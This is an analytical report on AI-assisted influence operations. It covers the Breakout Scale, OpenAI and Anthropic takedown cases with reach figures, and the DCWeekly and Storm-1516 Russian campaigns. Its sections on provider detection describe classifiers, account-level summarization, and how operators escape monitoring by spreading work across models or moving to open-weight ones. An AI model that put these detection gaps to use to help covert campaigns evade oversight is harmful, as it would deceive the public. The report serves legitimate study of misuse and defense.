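# Whether AI-assisted influence operations reach enough people to justify detection by AI companies

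## The question, the Breakout Scale and how AI companies detect campaigns

An influence operation is an effort to sway public or political opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and exiled opposition movements run these operations, as do commercial firms that sell them as a service (influence-for-hire). Online, operators usually invent people, news sites or institutes so that one sponsor's message seems to come from many unconnected sources.

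Companies that run large AI models now look for customers who use their products for influence operations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has been publishing accounts of the networks it bans since February 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has done the same since March 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and most of the content it found had drawn "little or no authentic engagement". Companies are still finding new campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that worked through invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators had set up a fake research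 organization. If few people read what such campaigns produce, detecting them may not be worth the effort.

### What counts as an influence operation

Definitions of influence operations differ slightly. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, defines them as efforts to influence public debate and decision-making "that rely in part or in whole on covert activity". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly describes deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who do not reveal their identity or intentions. Anthropic requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" with a concealed origin. Because of the word "typically", this definition can include state broadcasters that work under their own names. They have far larger audiences than a network of fake accounts,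 so including them greatly increases the measured reach of influence operations.

Under this definition, an influence operation can spread true or false information. Nimmo reserves the word "disinformation" for deliberately spreading false information. A true story is part of an influence operation if a sham local newspaper runs it on behalf of a foreign ministry, but a lie that a politician tells openly is not. A provider (a company that runs an AI model and can see how its users use it) therefore cannot recognize an operation by checking facts.

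An influence operation is AI-assisted if it uses an AI model for any part of its work, however mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation it calls High Five, run by Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The staff first gave ChatGPT social media posts about Philippine politics and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then had it write comments on each theme in bulk, mostly ten words or fewer, which praised President Bongbong Marcos or attacked the vice-president, Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran, and other comments appeared under news reports on Facebook. The staff also had ChatGPT draft sales pitches and statistics about the campaign, probably for the current client and future ones. Other operators use models for translation and to create fake personas.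 In another case from the same months, users who wrote their prompts in Chinese generated biographies for X accounts that posed as journalists and analysts, and had letters translated into English.

### How the Breakout Scale works

The Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in 2020, is the usual measure of influence operations. It has six categories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it to grade the operations they stop.

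| Category | What puts an operation there | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | A single platform, with no spread beyond the community where the operator planted the content | A 2017 Twitter campaign against Polish protesters: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, then nothing within a couple of hours |
| Two | Spread between communities on one platform, or presence on several platforms without any spread | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, which drew reactions only from its own members |
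| Three | Spread through several communities on several platforms, but no mainstream coverage | The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press took notice |
| Four | Coverage in mainstream media | Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation whose false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity or politician | Donald Trump's campaign claim in 2016 that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, after the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted the theory |
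| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led to resignations at the top of the party's national committee |

The scale tracks how a story spreads. Nimmo calls the place where the operator first plants it the insertion point, which may be a Facebook community or a single journalist's inbox. A breakout moment comes when the message spreads from there into a new community on its own, and one operation can have several in a row. His fullest example is the 2016 email theft. Russian military intelligence took thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee and invented a hacker persona, which it used to gather followers and pitch the leaks to reporters. WikiLeaks then offered to host later leaks, saying this would have "a much higher impact". The committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman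 Schultz, resigned after the release.

An operation can also move down the scale, since its category describes one moment. Nimmo's example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St. Petersburg that ran fake American accounts. Its content hardly spread in September 2014. It had reached the top category by late 2016, but in October 2019 it was back on a single platform with limited breakout.

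### Why the scale measures spread

Nimmo would have preferred to measure whether operations changed people's minds, but he thought this was impossible while an operation is running. Investigators would have to poll the target audience before, during and after the campaign, and they nearly always start partway through. Comments under a post can substitute for a poll, but only for the people who comment. State-run campaigns also tend to target large subjects, such as an election or a war, where many other things influence opinion at the same time.

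An operation's success also depends on what the operator wanted. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston, one against an Islamic center and one in its defense, and told the first group to bring firearms. When the story came out in 2017, analysts including Nimmo considered it a triumph in controlling people remotely, but he later had doubts. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters had turned up, compared with an estimated 60 on the other side, and nobody was hurt. No one can say whether the agency succeeded without knowing whether it wanted a crowd, a fight or just a photograph.

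An investigator can at least see where the content spread. Content has to reach a community before it can change anyone's beliefs there, and its spread leaves traces that a second investigator can check.

Nimmo uses the Internet Research Agency to explain why counting views is not enough. News outlets had reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the agency's content between January 2015 and August 2017. The figure left out Twitter, Instagram and YouTube. Adding them would not have helped much, because although the agency posted over 9 million tweets, more of them were in Russian than in English. The total established little more than that the agency ran a big operation. It did not show how much of the traffic came from fake accounts or how often any one person had seen the material.

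Nimmo himself says the scale approximates potential impact. A policymaker may repeat an operation's line in a debate, for example, and find that everyone rejects it. The top category is looser still, because a call for violence is enough to qualify. The Houston rallies count as Category Six despite their tiny turnout, since an investigator who had found the plan beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. A high category therefore does not prove that an operation reached a large audience. The scale also gives a provincial news site much the same weight as a national broadcaster.

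The people who apply the scale have a stake in the results. Nimmo is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). When he wrote the paper, he had access to Facebook data for his wider research, and Google, Facebook and Twitter were donors to Brookings, according to *The Breakout Scale*, the Brookings web page introducing the paper. It is hard to guess which way a provider's interest would bias its scores, because high scores make its investigators look necessary, while low scores suggest that its product did little damage. The better protection against bias is that outsiders can look up the public posts and articles behind a score when the provider names them.

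### Reach, engagement, breakout and belief

People discussing influence operations often conflate four things. Reach is the number of real people who see an operation's content. Authentic engagement means likes, replies and shares from real people, not from the operation's own accounts. Breakout is the spread of content beyond the community or platform where the operation planted it. Effect on belief is whether the content changed what anyone believes.

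An operation's visible engagement can greatly overstate its real audience. OpenAI's June 2025 cases include Sneer Review, an operation that probably originated in China. One of its two TikTok videos falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments, but OpenAI had seen the operators generate 220 comments for it, so most of the visible ones were probably the operation's own. The two videos had 25,000 likes between them, and posts from the operation's main X account typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI could not establish how many of those likes and views came from real people. It put the operation at the low end of Category Three if the figures were genuine, and was ready to lower the rating if they turned out to be fake.

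A social media company would have seen only the 199 comments. OpenAI could also see the text being written, so it could make the comparison that exposed them. Neither company could have observed the fourth quantity. Even if every like had been real, neither would have known whether any viewer thought worse of Baloch afterwards.

### How a provider finds an operation

Model-level detection means that an AI company finds influence operations from what users ask its model to do, and acts on what it finds. Platform-level enforcement is the equivalent at a social media company, which finds and removes the accounts that spread the content.

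Providers struggle to detect campaigns mainly because single requests usually look harmless. Many legitimate users also ask for a translated article, a change to some code, or a short comment praising a president. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025 update) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company sees in a "gray zone", where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work. Providers mostly can't see that context. For example, fifty comments become an influence operation when fifty fake people post them on another company's service. Blocking every such request would also block campaign staff, translators and marketers, so providers work in stages.

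Providers train their models to refuse some requests, which works best when the user states the purpose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The draft plan called for negative comments in bulk and for complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal seems to have delayed the operators by about two weeks at most. They did themselves more harm by regularly using ChatGPT to edit their documents, which gave OpenAI a description of a program with hundreds of staff and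 thousands of fake accounts.

**Automated classifiers** check conversations as they happen. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that these classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or specially trained to detect one kind of violation, and that several can run at once. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), they check both what the user typed and what Claude answered, before or after the answer is sent. When a classifier detects a violation, the system can give Claude extra instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The system has to handle trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless users.

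**Review across an account.** A classifier that scores one exchange at a time will miss harm that is visible only across several exchanges. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

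Their solution has two steps. A model first summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what came of it. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern of use, usually for one user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative exchanges so that a human reviewer can check the originals. The model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful behavior that nobody had thought to list.

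Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the first-pass summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present. Those figures come from sessions in which Claude operated a computer, where the worst real misuse found was some advertising spam. Anthropic says the method also helps it spot automated influence operations, which may look like violations "only in aggregate". That is plausible, but the percentages do not measure what share of influence operations the method catches.

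Human investigators then take over. OpenAI has a dedicated team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Investigators compare an account's activity with normal use, search the open internet for posts that match the model's output, and try to work out who is behind them. Investigations often begin with outside leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists outside partners and open sources alongside the company's own detection tools. A lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook, started one of OpenAI's investigations into Russian activity in Africa. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Some of what counts as model-level detection therefore depends on information from outside the company.

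When a provider bans a campaign, it closes the accounts and uses what it has learned to update its classifiers. Banned operators sometimes try to return, and OpenAI believes that the people behind High Five tried several times.

**Shared leads.** Last, the provider passes identifying details such as web domains and account names to social media companies, other providers and sometimes governments. This can help companies connect their separate findings. After Anthropic exposed an influence-for-hire network in 2025, OpenAI recognized the actor behind an operation it had disrupted the year before.

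A social media company usually detects an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI provider may detect it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material, but Anthropic concedes that it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. To learn what became of the content, it has to search the open internet and ask others. Providers see even less when operators spread their work over several models. Nimmo told reporters, in a call that Axios covered, that investigators then get "just a glimpse". Providers' reach figures therefore count only the content they managed to match online, and may well be too low.

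### Three questions in one

Whether reach justifies model-level detection depends on three separate questions. One is how many real people the campaigns have reached and how far they have broken out, excluding fake engagement.

Another question is how much of that reach is due to AI. In one of OpenAI's February 2026 cases, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. Since all the texts came from the same batch, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the gap better than the use of AI did. Six tweets are a small sample, and the comparison only concerns how well a given post does. AI could still matter by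 letting a small staff write far more posts, or write in languages none of them speak.

The hardest question is how much harm detection averts compared with the same effort spent elsewhere, such as on platform-level enforcement, on editors who check their contributors, or on action against influence-for-hire firms. Low reach is ambiguous evidence, because an operation may have no audience either because it was ineffective or because the provider stopped it early. Anthropic reports that it stopped operations before they found an audience in several of its cases. A blocked operator may also move to another model or tool (displacement), perhaps to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its maker seeing how it is used. A ban therefore averts only the difference between the harm the operation would have done without the ban and the harm it does after moving.

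In the Takaichi campaign that difference looks small. The operators ran it without ChatGPT, and its YouTube videos still had single-digit views. The user reported that social media platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. But OpenAI also learned how the wider program worked and could warn others about it, which neither reach figures nor the Breakout Scale would capture.

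## OpenAI's low-scoring takedowns, 2024 to June 2026

The finding that AI-assisted influence operations reach few people began with OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the company's first report on the subject. It covers five operations that OpenAI stopped in the three months before May 2024. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, ran the fifth. None scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, so none had caught on with real communities.

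The weakest operation, which OpenAI named Bad Grammar, stayed in Category One. Its Russian operators used OpenAI's models to debug code for posting automatically on Telegram, and then to write replies in Russian and English to particular posts. At least a dozen accounts published the replies, and sometimes two personas took opposite sides under the same post. Hardly anyone liked or answered the replies, and they were usually a minority of the comments on a post, so they did not drown out other commenters. A few were refusal messages from the model, which the operators had evidently not read.

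OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that AI helped all five operations produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. The operators used some of the extra text to fake an audience. Spamouflage, the Chinese network, posted a criticism of the dissident Cai Xia on X and then wrote all the replies. Real people seldom joined in, and Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* reports that some of those who did were calling the posts fake. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased any operation's reach. Low engagement doesn't quite prove that, since an operation with few readers might have had even fewer without AI, but with so few readers the difference would hardly matter.

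### A hoax about AI outperforms the real thing

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) ranks its influence cases by how far they spread and puts a hoax first. On June 18, 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll's software. The message suggested that the user had run out of credits for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and showed instructions in Russian to argue for Donald Trump in English. The code in the message was invalid and misnamed the model. Whoever ran the account, probably someone in the United States, had earlier used OpenAI's models to pick fights on X about topics ranging from fantasy games to whether the Earth is flat, but seems to have written the hoax post by hand.

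One screenshot showed the post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Tweets about the post spread at least a thousand times further, and journalists began asking OpenAI about it. The company placed the hoax at the upper end of Category Three. People shared it because they enjoyed the idea of an inept Russian troll, and none of the networks that used AI in earnest produced anything as appealing.

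One of those networks, A2Z, used AI at almost every stage. It ran about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook, many of which praised Azerbaijan's government, and used OpenAI's models to write the accounts' biographies, analyze other people's posts and draft replies in many languages. OpenAI thought an operation of this size would once have needed a large team. The most popular X account OpenAI found had 222 followers. Real people sometimes replied, which put A2Z at the top of Category Two. After OpenAI banned it in early June, the accounts stopped posting throughout the election periods in the European Union, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, and the new posts that looked AI-written did not come from OpenAI's models.

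The reach of a Rwandan network is harder to judge. It posted thousands of tweets supporting the governing party before the country's 2024 election, and none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. But its hashtags occasionally made the top ten trends in Rwanda, which would have shown them to people who followed none of its accounts. The party's official account, with over 300,000 followers, also used one of those hashtags, so nobody can tell how much the AI-written tweets contributed.

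According to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024), Nimmo told reporters that operators were still experimenting and that OpenAI had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to build higher audiences".

### The exceptions in the news pages

The first clear exception came in February 2025. A group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, wrote English comments against Cai Xia, which fake accounts posted on X to little effect. The group also had ChatGPT translate Chinese-language articles about American social problems into Spanish and expand them. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the results, often on the same day. One article carried a "sponsored" label, and a user had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organization, so the group probably paid to publish at least some of the articles. OpenAI named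 the operation Sponsored Discontent and put it in Category Four because the sites are widely read, but it could not find out how many people had read the articles.

Scores in the June 2025 report were low again. High Five, the Philippine marketing campaign, was meant to flood the comment sections of news outlets on Facebook. OpenAI saw it generate several hundred comments for one news post, which attracted about 23,000 comments in total. STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that OpenAI had banned in August 2024, returned and wrote tweets about Scottish independence and Irish reunification. The tweets typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes.

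The February 2026 report added two more operations at the low end of Category Four. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users worked from several countries, and one was a hired operator in Pakistan whose instructions were to post 20 times a day from every fake account. The operation ran Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets, with a few hundred followers each. It also left complaints under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts about music because the magazine had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". Typical Facebook posts got single-digit engagement. Some of the operation's articles still appeared on regional news sites, and OpenAI does not know how they were accepted.

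No Bell, a probably Russian operation, wrote commentary on African politics. Many of its articles carried the byline of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library or Norway's national research database, and his portrait matched a picture of a law student in St. Petersburg. The byline appears on 53 articles online, including one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*. The operation's most successful Facebook page had about 3,000 followers when Meta removed it.

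On social media, these two operations did no better than those in Category Two. They scored higher because a news site had published their work, but OpenAI had no readership figures for the articles. The record is good evidence that most of the operations OpenAI exposed failed to build an audience with fake accounts, but much weaker evidence of how many people read the ones that got into newspapers.

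OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more campaigns that almost nobody noticed. The Data Center Bandwagon users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centers for rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted these on X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful spread and did not assign the campaign a category. The Tech and Tariffs users requested cartoons about American trade policy and specified that they should show Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI put this campaign in Category One. The campaign's accounts seemed to belong to a wider network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI reported that both campaigns had failed, even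 though it had an obvious interest in exposing them, since one attacked the data centers its industry depends on and the other was linked to attacks on the company itself.

The table lists the main influence cases in these reports. It ends before the higher ratings that OpenAI gave in August and October 2026.

| Published | Operation | Use of AI | Engagement OpenAI observed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
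| May 2024 | Bad Grammar (Russia) | Telegram comments, code | Very few likes or replies | One |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger (Russia), Spamouflage (China), International Union of Virtual Media (Iran), Zero Zeno (STOIC, Israel) | Comments, articles, translation, code | No substantial audience | Two at most |
| Oct. 2024 | Russian "troll" hoax | Earlier posts only | Tweets about it spread at least 1,000 times further than the original | Three, upper end |
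| Oct. 2024 | Stop News (Russia) | Articles, comments, images | Mostly double-digit followings on X | Three, later lowered to Two |
| Oct. 2024 | A2Z | Personas, analysis, replies | At most 222 followers on X; some real replies | Two, top end |
| Oct. 2024 | STORM-2035 (Iran) | Articles, comments | Few or no likes on most posts | Two, low end |
| Oct. 2024 | Rwandan election network | Thousands of tweets | Single digits; hashtags sometimes trended | Potentially Two |
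| Oct. 2024 | Corrupt Comment (against Alexei Navalny's foundation) | Replies on X | Mostly no followers and no replies | One |
| Feb. 2025 | Sponsored Discontent (China) | Spanish articles, English comments | Minimal on X; readership of articles unknown | Four |
| Feb. 2025 | STORM-2035 and International Union of Virtual Media, returning | Tweets, articles | Single digits, if any | Two, low end |
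| June 2025 | Sneer Review (China) | Comments, internal review | 25,000 likes on two videos, possibly fake | Three, low end, if genuine |
| June 2025 | High Five (Philippines) | Comments, sales pitches | Single digits per comment | Two |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus (China) | Posts, biographies, translation | No significant authentic engagement | Two, low end |
| June 2025 | Helgoland Bite (Russia) | German posts and articles | 1,755 Telegram subscribers; 27,000 followers on X | Two, upper end |
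| June 2025 | Uncle Spam (China) | Posts on both sides of US debates, logos | Few or no likes on most posts | Two |
| June 2025 | STORM-2035, returning | Tweets | 150 to 350 views, no likes | One |
| Oct. 2025 | Stop News, returning | Video scripts, articles | About 255,000 views on YouTube; no sign of resharing | Two |
| Oct. 2025 | Nine—emdash Line (China) | Posts, advice on gaining followers | Minimal, often from its own accounts | Two |
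| Feb. 2026 | Trolling Stone | Articles, comments | Single digits on Facebook; articles on Argentine sites | Four, low end |
| Feb. 2026 | No Bell (Russia) | Articles, Facebook posts | Up to 3,000 followers; articles on African sites | Four, low end |
| Feb. 2026 | Fish Food (Russia) | Posts for Rybar and other accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | Three, top end |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Comments, comic strips, work reports | No meaningful spread | No rating given |
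| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments, cartoons | Little or none | One |

Apart from the hoax, five operations scored above Category Two, three of them through news sites. OpenAI found and chose to publicly report all of these operations, and it stopped some when they had barely started.

### From prompt to audience: Stop News

Stop News was a campaign that took a lot of work and had a modest result. OpenAI first banned the operation in 2024, when it appeared to be the work of a Russian marketing company. The operators returned in 2025 with a plan for short videos aimed at French-speaking Africa.

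The Stop News operators would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a video script. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the script into French. For many of the videos, it also wrote hashtags and a description designed to rank well in searches. Some of the videos appeared on a YouTube channel linked to the operation's website for Africa. Others, with an AI-generated newsreader, appeared on YouTube and TikTok channels that did not use the Stop News name. One TikTok video praised Russia's Africa Corps. Its French caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so someone had probably transcribed the soundtrack without knowing French well enough to check it.

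OpenAI found that the two newsreader channels, one on YouTube and one on TikTok, had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, an average of 5,100 each, and the 56 TikTok videos averaged 105 likes. On X, the operation's main account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that any news outlet had cited them.

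The result was Category Two. A quarter of a million views is a good deal more than most of the other operations got, even if some of the views were fake, but the Breakout Scale doesn't count views on a channel that the operator runs. An operation in a low category can therefore still have a fair number of viewers.

OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three. The operation's fake British news sites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire, among others, and announcements of them appeared on the partners' own websites. VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add the announcements without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI publicly lowered the rating, which is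 some evidence that it does not inflate its scores on purpose. But outsiders, rather than OpenAI, discovered that its best evidence of real engagement had been planted.

### Why more text did not bring more readers

Since its first report, OpenAI has attributed the low scores to operators' lack of distribution. A language model makes text easy to produce, but a post has to appear where people are already looking, and there it competes with everything that real people post. An operator needs an account with followers, an outlet with readers, or money for advertising. A model provides none of these, so an operator who adopts one produces more material for the same small audience. Nimmo told NPR that operators would struggle without "the distribution systems to land it in front of people".

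The best test so far is the batch of tweets that the Rybar-linked user generated from a single prompt, in the operation OpenAI named Fish Food. The most-viewed tweet got at least 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed one, and the account that posted it had about 725 times as many followers. Follower counts thus account for most of the gap, though not all of it, and matter far more than which of the tweets an account posts. But the comparison includes no human-written tweets from the same accounts, so it doesn't show whether those accounts would have done better or worse with a human writer.

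The operators seem to agree that distribution matters. One user in the Fish Food operation had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including management of X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The Data Center Bandwagon users had ChatGPT polish a report about Facebook that recommended buying advertisements and patiently developing believable everyday personas.

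Follower counts explain less of a video's reach on platforms where software recommends clips to people who don't know the channel. The Stop News channel on TikTok had about 1,900 followers, but its videos got between 87 and 63,300 views. AI use can't explain that difference either, since the operators used it throughout. But if recommendations can occasionally give an unknown channel a large audience, making more videos gives operators more chances to reach one, and AI makes videos easier to produce.

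A model can also help an operator distribute content through someone else's channels. Sponsored Discontent needed publishable Spanish, and No Bell needed essays that an editor would accept from a supposed academic. Human writers could have supplied both, as they did for decades, but they would have cost more. The distribution argument is convincing for comment spam but much less so for articles planted in the press.

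If most operations fail because they lack an audience, the customers who matter are those who already have one. OpenAI's models were writing for Rybar's main Telegram channel, which has some 1.4 million subscribers. Dozens of failed comment networks are very little evidence of what such a customer could do, so low average reach across operations is not very reassuring.

### Watching operations that fail

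Despite the low scores, Nimmo warned in the same NPR interview that operations which have failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them". OpenAI's 2024 report also says that the five operations it covers could reach higher categories if journalists, influencers or politicians unwittingly amplified them. Goldstein and DiResta, who study online propaganda at Georgetown and Stanford, agreed in a June 2024 op-ed for *MIT Technology Review* that most of the campaigns had achieved little. A summary by CSET, Goldstein's center at Georgetown, quotes them on the need to "rightsize" the threat. They also called for companies to share data and watch for such campaigns together.

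Influence operations have broken out suddenly before. The Internet Research Agency went from almost no spread in 2014 to the top of the scale two years later. In a smaller example, the users behind Sponsored Discontent could not get anyone to read their comments on X but were also placing articles in Peruvian newspapers. Failed operations are worth watching partly because their operators may try another channel.

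AI companies may not need to be the ones who first detect these operations. OpenAI began its first Stop News investigation after reading a report by Meta, and it found STORM-2035 through Microsoft and the Rwandan network through researchers at Clemson University. Leads from Meta also started the Uncle Spam and No Bell cases. OpenAI often helped by linking parts of an operation. In the STORM-2035 case, it used the users' prompts to link a set of Iranian websites to social media accounts that nobody had publicly linked to them. Meta then connected one of those accounts to an older Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland.

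The value of this vigilance depends on how often failed operations later succeed, and OpenAI's reports contain only a little evidence on this. Three operations that OpenAI had banned and rated returned to its models and were rated again. The International Union of Virtual Media and, after the correction, Stop News were rated no higher than Category Two, and STORM-2035 fell from Category Two to Category One. The bans and publicity may have held these operations back, or they might have failed to find an audience anyway.

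## DCWeekly and Storm-1516: cheaper output and open-weight models

OpenAI's cases rarely show what operators achieved without AI. DCWeekly, a Russian-run news site, allows a comparison because it copied other outlets' articles for months, then switched to AI almost overnight. The site claimed to be American, and none of its journalists existed. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. By then it had helped to spread more than a dozen fictional stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, as well as members of the US Congress, repeated one story that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

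### DCWeekly before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, every article was copied from one of a handful of other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators changed little except the name of the original outlet. From that day on, searches for the articles' wording found no matches, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets, chiefly Fox News and Russian state media, had published the same day. One of the first new articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

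After the switch to AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier months earlier in the year. The researchers used those months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with that period would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff. AI also seems to have helped choose the stories. Some articles went online with a leftover score, and a Fox News piece about alleged abuses at the US tax agency got 75 because it might damage trust in government.

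The articles' subjects also changed. The researchers used a language model to score how much each article was about a given topic, from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel in October, but the increases in the scores for guns and crime remained when the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

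The paper also reports that the site covered a wider range of topics after adopting AI, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its measure of diversity, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45, describes how many topics a typical article mixes, so a site that covered twenty subjects, one per article, could score close to zero. The change in sources is easier to interpret. When the operators were copying articles, they needed stories that already had the right slant, but with AI they could take a mainstream report and have the model add the slant. Some published articles still had the model's notes attached, including a note that the text favored Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

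To test whether the switch had hurt quality, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before it and ten published after. They analyzed 880 responses. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles, the survey could have missed a modest difference. The older articles were stolen from The Gateway Pundit and RT, so the survey compared the AI's output with professional propaganda, not with what the operation's own staff could write.

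The study did not measure how many people read the site. Wack and colleagues think that most of the articles were there to make the planted stories look like the work of a real newspaper. The 2.4-fold increase was in these filler articles, and the study does not show that AI helped the operators invent more stories like the one about the yachts.

### What links DCWeekly to Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has been active since at least August 2023. Wack and colleagues describe DCWeekly only as part of a Russian campaign, so the link between DCWeekly and Storm-1516 depends on other evidence. VIGINUM, the French agency, analyzed 77 Storm-1516 operations, including the yacht story, in a report issued by the SGDSN, the French government's defense and security secretariat.

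The sites that replaced DCWeekly are a further link. Several appeared within months of its exposure, posing as newspapers in other American cities and using the same methods. Wack and colleagues cite Recorded Future (2024) on these sites' use of AI. In that report, the security company describes a network it calls CopyCop, which rewrites mainstream news with AI. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia, runs the network. According to the SGDSN report, CopyCop's sites and accounts were the first to publish the story in at least 18 of the 77 operations.

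The French report treats CopyCop as a separate network that takes part in Storm-1516, while Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) treats the two names as synonyms. Under either definition, a shared story and shared methods connect DCWeekly to Storm-1516, but DCWeekly's articles represent only the part of the operation that fills websites with content.

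Several governments and companies attribute Storm-1516 to Russian state actors. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The US Treasury has sanctioned a Moscow organization, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, over deepfakes and false stories about candidates in the 2024 American election. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence says the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for the operation's servers and AI tools.

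Storm-1516 reaches far more people than most of the networks OpenAI has banned. Recorded Future found that Storm-1516's stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four on the Breakout Scale and have reached Category Five. Meduza reports that JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories and that former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene shared one. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 97 million views for 12 of Storm-1516's false claims about France and Germany in the first half of 2025, or about 8 million per claim.

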